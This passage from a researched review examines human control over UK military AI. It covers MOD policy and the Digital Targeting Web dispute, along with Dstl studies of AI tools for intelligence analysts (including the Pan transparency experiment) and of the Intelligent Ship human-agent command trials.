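The report also presents 17 possible methods for keeping control. They range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. Measures of situation awareness could help to assess people's understanding. The group found no universal solution and hopes that others will develop the methods for practical use.

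The "holistic bowtie model" links a person and a machine to organisations, societies and larger systems such as the Earth. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, including Boardman, published it in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024) before the report came out, although GovConExec describes the report as introducing it. A model this broad can help a project team notice people it has forgotten, such as regulators or civilians near the base. It is less useful to an engineer who needs to know whether 20 seconds is enough.

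### What the MOD requires

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the MOD opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" (quoted by Boardman and McNeish). The level of control may vary with the system and its context, but the MOD calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". It also requires a clear account of how people control AI-enabled systems and of the limits of that control.

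In November 2024 the MOD followed this with JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. A Joint Service Publication sets rules for the whole of defence, so MOD teams must follow JSP 936, whereas HFM-330's example requirements are not binding on them. The directive sets out how to put the 2022 principles into practice and makes senior officers responsible for overseeing this in their parts of the ministry.

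The policy and the research both cover the whole lifecycle and let the right amount of control depend on context. They therefore share a weakness, since "context-appropriate" leaves as much open as "sufficient" does. "Involvement" is also a looser word than "control", as the landmine example shows.

### The dispute over the Digital Targeting Web

The most public argument about this policy concerns the Digital Targeting Web, an MOD programme that came out of the Strategic Defence Review. It will connect sensors that find targets, people or software that decide what to do, and the weapons or other means of acting on it. *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a broad concept that joins separate targeting projects rather than a single system. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, these projects include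 the Navy's Maritime Fighting Web, the RAF's NEXUS and the Army's Project Asgard, which helps soldiers find and attack distant targets. The Army deployed a prototype of Asgard on a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025.

Dstl says in *Building the Digital Targeting Web* that it and its partners are developing the web's underlying technology. But the MOD decides how much human involvement the web will have, and Boardman and McNeish's paper does not endorse those choices.

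MOD slides from 2026 describe the Digital Targeting Web as "autonomous by default, human by exception", according to a report published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 13 November. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* similarly includes "Assume automation; prove trust" among its criteria. It calls for operations at machine speed, with explanations, security and audit trails that nobody can alter. An audit trail would help investigators establish what happened and who was responsible, but it would not give an operator any more time beforehand.

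Much of a targeting network consists of passing data around, and software could do this by default while a person still approved every strike, so the slogan does not by itself show that the MOD plans to let machines decide whom to attack. If the slogan also covers attacks, it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 policy unless the limits set in advance are very tight. If the software decides which cases are exceptional under "human by exception", it will refer those in which it has low confidence to a person and proceed with the rest, including any in which it has high confidence but is wrong. For example, if it handles 1,000 cases and refers 50, and 20 of the other 950 are mistakes, no person will review those 20 in time to correct them.

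Critics think the MOD's policy is too vague to ensure meaningful human control. The MOD says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and argues that nobody can tell how it will work in practice. The campaign group was responding to MOD contracts with 26 companies for software to support the Army's targeting decisions. Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and accountability, and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties".

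The charge of vagueness is fair, at least until the MOD publishes the account of control that its policy requires. Cole's prediction about casualties is less certain, because the effect of speed depends on how the MOD uses the time it saves. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from ten minutes to one, a headquarters could give the other nine minutes to the person who checks the target, or it could prepare ten times as many targets. Giving the checker more time would strengthen control, but preparing more targets could leave that person as rushed as the analyst who had 12 seconds per target. Cole has some reason to expect the MOD to prepare more targets, because Project Asgard is meant to find and attack more distant targets, and speed and scale are priorities in the challenge book.

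A minister may also have softened the policy in public. Barrientos, in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, reports that Al Carns, as armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might make it necessary to remove people from targeting decisions. The article, from a consumer technology site, is weak evidence of a change in policy. Carns's reported position is still stricter than the slogan on the slides, where human involvement is the exception.

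Others accept the programme's aims but worry about how the MOD will carry them out. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, Noah Sylvia calls the web a strong concept whose success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for safeguards as the government's ambitions grow. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, from the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises official secrecy and the MOD's reliance on private contractors.

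The dispute affects the lifecycle approach most directly on the question of civilian harm. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the MOD for failing to record such harm. If the criticism is right, commanders lack the information they most need at the debrief stage, because they cannot correct a targeting system for errors that have not been recorded.

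## How are human-machine teams designed and tested for intelligence analysis and command?

It is hard to test whether a machine has improved an intelligence analyst's work, because people often cannot tell whether the analysis was wrong. If an analyst warns of an invasion that never comes, the warning may have been mistaken, or it may have prompted the troop movements that deterred the invasion. Dstl describes its attempts at such testing in another biscuit book, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), which draws on interviews with analysts and on watching them use old systems and new AI tools.

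### Puzzles and mysteries

Dstl borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton. A puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, has a definite, checkable answer, and more information brings the analyst closer to it. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, depends on human behaviour and has no answer yet. The analyst can only decide which events to watch for and work out how they might be related.

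Experiments suit puzzles better than mysteries, because a mystery has no known right answer to score against. For a puzzle, researchers could hide ten tanks in a set of satellite images and count how many the analysts find with and without an AI detector. Dstl ran structured experiments on analysts working with AI, measuring things such as speed, accuracy, heart rate and the analysts' own opinions, and found the experiments less helpful than it had hoped. Few military analysts are free to take part, so the results may not reach statistical significance. Once a commander has acted on a piece of analysis, nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision.

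Researchers could deal with this last problem by giving the AI tool to half the analysts at random and comparing the two groups, since they wouldn't need to know what would have happened in any single case. But that takes a lot of analysts, so the shortage of people may be the more serious obstacle.

### Dstl's method, applied to crime figures

Dstl found three ways people have tried to improve intelligence analysis. Some focus on knowledge, asking where data came from and what would justify believing it. Others focus on psychology, including the analyst's skill, tiredness and biases. Others take a systems approach and set standard procedures for everyone to follow. Any of these can backfire. A team can spend months cleaning data and remove what made it meaningful. Constant warnings about bias can leave analysts doubting everything they see, and procedures can become more important than the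 people using them. Dstl advises considering all three approaches together.

Its practical method starts with how people produced the data, using crime figures as an example. Officers on the beat decide whether to record an offence or give a verbal warning, and a crime they prevent may leave no record. Suppose two streets each have 100 offences a month, but officers patrol the first more heavily and record 60 offences there against 20 in the second. Software trained on these records would rate the first street three times as dangerous. If the police then sent more patrols there, the gap in the records would probably grow. Cleaning the data would not correct this, because the missing offences were never recorded.

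The next step is to map the analyst's task and its decision points. Dstl recommends cognitive task analysis, in which researchers find out what cues an expert notices, what the expert expects, and where the critical decisions come. In the crime example, researchers might find that the hardest decision is whether a rise in the figures reflects more crime or more patrols, so a useful tool would show patrol hours beside recorded offences. Analysts should also help choose the measures of success. They might care more about how often the tool helps them spot a false rise than about how many maps it draws.

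Dstl suggests measuring workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Analysts can fill it in before a new tool arrives, just afterwards, and again once they are used to the tool. Dstl says analysts need a firm promise that nobody is using the questionnaire to judge their performance. The tool should show how it reached its answers, and the team should test it in a working office, collect feedback, change it and try again.

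Tracing the data is probably the most worthwhile of these steps. It could reveal the problem with the crime figures before the police bought any software, whereas a workload questionnaire might show only that officers found the misleading maps easy to read.

### Biased analysts or skilled ones?

Dstl's preference for testing in real settings comes partly from a dispute about how good human judgement is. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple statistical methods made more accurate predictions than experts did. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later found many predictable errors in quick, intuitive thinking. Richards Heuer of the CIA applied this research to intelligence analysis and promoted structured techniques that make analysts set out and check their reasoning. Later work used computers to supply the logic that intuition lacks.

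Naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide under pressure in real settings, gives a more favourable picture of intuition. Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually recognise a fire as similar to an earlier one, imagine doing what worked then, and act if the imagined result looks good, rather than listing and comparing options. Dstl thinks technologists often ignore this research. Some analysts told Dstl that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

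The two schools have mostly studied different kinds of work. A fire commander attends many fires and learns within minutes whether a judgement was right, while an analyst may wait a decade to learn whether one foreign policy prediction was right. In a joint 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition should be trusted only where events are regular enough to learn from and people have had the chance to learn. This is a problem for Dstl's position that intuition is sometimes the only recourse when the right answer is unknowable, because analysts have had the least chance to develop good intuition in those cases.

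Dstl criticises bias research because people cannot say how far a bias has led an analyst astray unless they know the right answer. It compares the analyst to a sailor looking for a secret beach, whose boss afterwards recommends more sleep and better glasses but cannot say where the beach was. This is fair, but some errors can be detected without knowing the answer. For example, software could easily catch the mistake if an analyst put the chance of an attack at 40% within six months and 30% within a year. Those estimates are inconsistent whatever happens, because the year includes the six months.

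Dstl has a good case for field testing, since a laboratory may not reveal that a tool is useless on a slow network or during three simultaneous crises. But the book contains no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how much each of its eight principles improves analysis, or whether some do not help at all. Dstl accepts that users may misjudge their own performance but still considers their experience relevant. That experience is relevant to whether they will use the tool, but it does not show that their judgements have improved. Even a fall in workload is ambiguous, because it could result from analysts accepting everything the AI suggests.

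One partial solution would be to break mysteries into smaller questions whose answers will be known soon. Analysts could estimate the chance that a government will sign a particular treaty by June, rather than predict its foreign policy in ten years, which nobody could score yet. Researchers could then collect a few hundred of these estimates and compare the accuracy of those made with and without the tool.

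### Pan, an assistant for investigators

Some of Dstl's published research measures how analysts perform. Sam Hepenstal of Dstl worked with Middlesex University on Pan, a conversational agent that retrieves information for criminal investigations when an analyst asks a question in ordinary language. In *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues explain why this can be dangerous. An analyst who asks whether two people are linked might be told "No link found" because the software searched only for direct links, even though the two have a close friend in common.

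Pan's design draws on Klein's research. The researchers interviewed four experienced analysts about a memorable investigation, inferred 658 questions the analysts had needed to answer, and built processes to answer those types of question. Pan can show the analyst the goal and limits of each process it used.

*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) tested whether these descriptions help. Ten analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service each tried to work out who owned a phone involved in an illegal gun sale. All ten could see a diagram of the people, phones and companies that Pan had found, but only five could see the descriptions of how it had searched. Hepenstal and colleagues then compared the number of events per ten minutes of work.

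| Measure | Result with the descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks that showed understanding of Pan | More | 0.042 |
| Remarks that showed misunderstanding of Pan | Fewer | 0.005 |
| Pauses of over three minutes between questions | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Remarks that showed understanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.485 |
| Remarks that showed misunderstanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.364 |

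The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the descriptions had no effect. With five tests, one could easily come out below the usual limit of 0.05 by luck, so a common correction lowers the limit to 0.01. The results for misunderstandings and pauses are still below it, but the first result is not.

The analysts' remarks suggest that the descriptions helped by showing the limits of Pan's searches. When asked about "connections", Pan searched no further than three links away. One analyst at first assumed that if Pan had found no path, none existed. The analyst then read the description ("but it is only looking for three") and later planned further questions to get round the limit. Another analyst, who did not have the descriptions, guessed wrongly what the search covered and discounted a key potential suspect. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations help when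 they show where a system may fail.

Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that transparency improved the analysts' reasoning and led to better-informed hypotheses. The results support only the narrower conclusion that the analysts understood the tool better and worked faster. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis, but the case had too little evidence to confirm any of them, so the study could not score them for accuracy. With five people in each group, the tests would reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.7 standard deviations or more, so a smaller effect on understanding of the case could have gone unnoticed. Because of Covid, a researcher operated Pan for every analyst over a video call and could see who had the descriptions, which might have influenced the sessions. Hepenstal and colleagues call this an initial study, and a larger one with a solved case would be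 a good next step.

### Intelligent Ship

Dstl's largest published project on command is Intelligent Ship, in which AI agents and human officers share the work of running a warship. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes about ten agents on a common network. One agent navigates and avoids collisions, another manages the engines and power, and others rank incoming threats or predict the enemy's next move. Dstl's military advisers played the commanding officer and four other officers in a simulator at Portsdown West, where they had to deal with an enemy blockade of the English Channel.

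In slides from September 2021, Dstl planned the final evaluation for February 2022. It probably took place around then, since the phase ended that March. Over five runs, the evaluation compared agents that each advised their operator separately with agents that also exchanged information directly. The officers then answered questionnaires about workload, trust and their awareness of the situation.

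Networking the agents seemed to make the officers feel less rushed, and may have reduced their mental effort. The officers also generally talked to each other less. However, they were less aware of the situation in the planning and transit stages. Someone who works out a route learns where the shallows and the enemy are, and may miss much of this if the agents deliver a finished plan. A lower workload is therefore not enough to show that a team is working well.

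Cooke and Tate call these results only "indicative", because there were few officers, they had little training with the agents, and they never swapped roles. The order of the runs is another problem. One passage of the report puts the separate agents first, while another puts the networked agents first, and either order means that one of the two main findings could be a practice effect. If the networked runs came first, the officers' awareness may have been better in the later runs because they had practised. If the networked runs came second, practice could explain why the officers felt less rushed.

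Networking seemed to lower the officers' "propensity to trust" automation in general, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". Other statements, such as "I can rely on the system", measured trust in the ship itself, and Cooke and Tate do not report that networking reduced that trust.

The officers also had trouble telling what the agents were doing. In the first two evaluations they kept asking each other whether the system was carrying out its tasks, because many automatic processes gave little confirmation. The contractor built a dashboard to show the agents' activity, but the servers could not run it alongside the agents during the final evaluation. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke's 2024 paper on the whole project, adds that trust and awareness suffered when officers could not tell whether an agent had failed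 to find a plan or was still calculating. A simple "still working" message might have helped more than a detailed explanation of the AI.

Many of these problems began with the design. In the earlier phases, Dstl chose agents to cover a broad range of naval tasks and then gave them to officers in their existing roles. *The Intelligent Ship competition document*, in which Dstl invited companies to bid for Phase 3, describes these operators as "effectively overlaid onto the system". In Phase 3, the human roles and the agents were instead designed together, starting from the task of defending a ship against air attack.

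It produced a framework for deciding how much to automate, based on factors such as available time, risk and complexity. A decision might be fully automated, shared, or left to a person with advice from the machine. The level could change during a mission, such as when an officer has too much to do. Taking back control could then cause problems if automation has reduced the officer's awareness in the way the phase 2 results suggest. Tate and Cooke want a clear policy on when the level may change, so that officers always know what they are responsible for.

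Phase 3 also examined what to do when agents' plans conflict. For example, the navigation agent might plan to turn to avoid a tanker, while the weapons agent plans to hold course and keep a laser pointed at a missile. An "arbitrator" would compare the two plans, check whether there is enough power for them, and rank them in a way it can explain. It could use fixed rules, which are easy to explain but cannot cover every case, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The officer should probably still see the losing plan when the ranking is close, because a conflict between agents is a useful warning that the decision is difficult.

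These are mostly proposals. Tate and Cooke acknowledge that the project's experiments have not used realistic data, so nobody knows how well the team would cope with a faulty radar or missing reports. They also think it would be hard to show that such a new system is better than a ship's existing command team, which has trained for years on mature equipment.

In a later Dstl trial on land, one operator controlled three uncrewed air and ground vehicles, which detected and classified threats. The trial showed that soldiers can control such vehicles from a crewed command vehicle. Testing whether three is too many would require a comparison like the one on the ship, measuring the operator's awareness as they controlled one, two and then three vehicles.

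### Language models for analysts and commanders

Dstl has also begun to study large language models for this kind of work, but the public accounts mostly describe what the models could do. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* covers research with the engineering company Frazer-Nash on using the models to summarise the huge amount of data that wargames produce. Despite the title, the text claims only that the models "could" solve the challenge. Frazer-Nash (2025) sees "great potential" to reduce the burden on operators. Price, Coutino and colleagues, at Dstl and the training company CAE, consider language models for course-of-action analysis, in which staff compare possible plans before a commander chooses one.

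Dstl's search for new technologies offers a clearer baseline for measurement. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, Dstl's analysts used to review up to 800 articles a month, and only 1% led to anything useful. Dstl's new system sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics, and picks out papers with few links to others, which may be the most original. It filters articles by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and language models then assess documents against a set of criteria.

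A higher hit rate would save the analysts time, but it would not show how much the system misses. Suppose 100,000 articles include 100 useful ones, and the system selects 50 articles, of which 10 are useful. Its hit rate is 20%, but it has missed 90 useful articles. Checking a random sample of the rejected articles would be slow, since 1,000 of them would contain only about one useful article. Dstl could instead run the system on papers from ten years ago and see whether it finds the technologies that later became important. Even this test would overstate the language models' performance, because they have probably learned from more recent text which technologies became important.

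Pan's kind of transparency would also be harder to achieve with a language model. In the 2023 test, Pan had only ten processes, each with a short description of its limits. Nobody can write a similar list for a model that will attempt almost any request. Designers could have the model run fixed searches like Pan's and show the analyst each search's limits. The analyst would then know, for example, that a search had stopped at three links, but would still have to check whether the model had summarised the results correctly.
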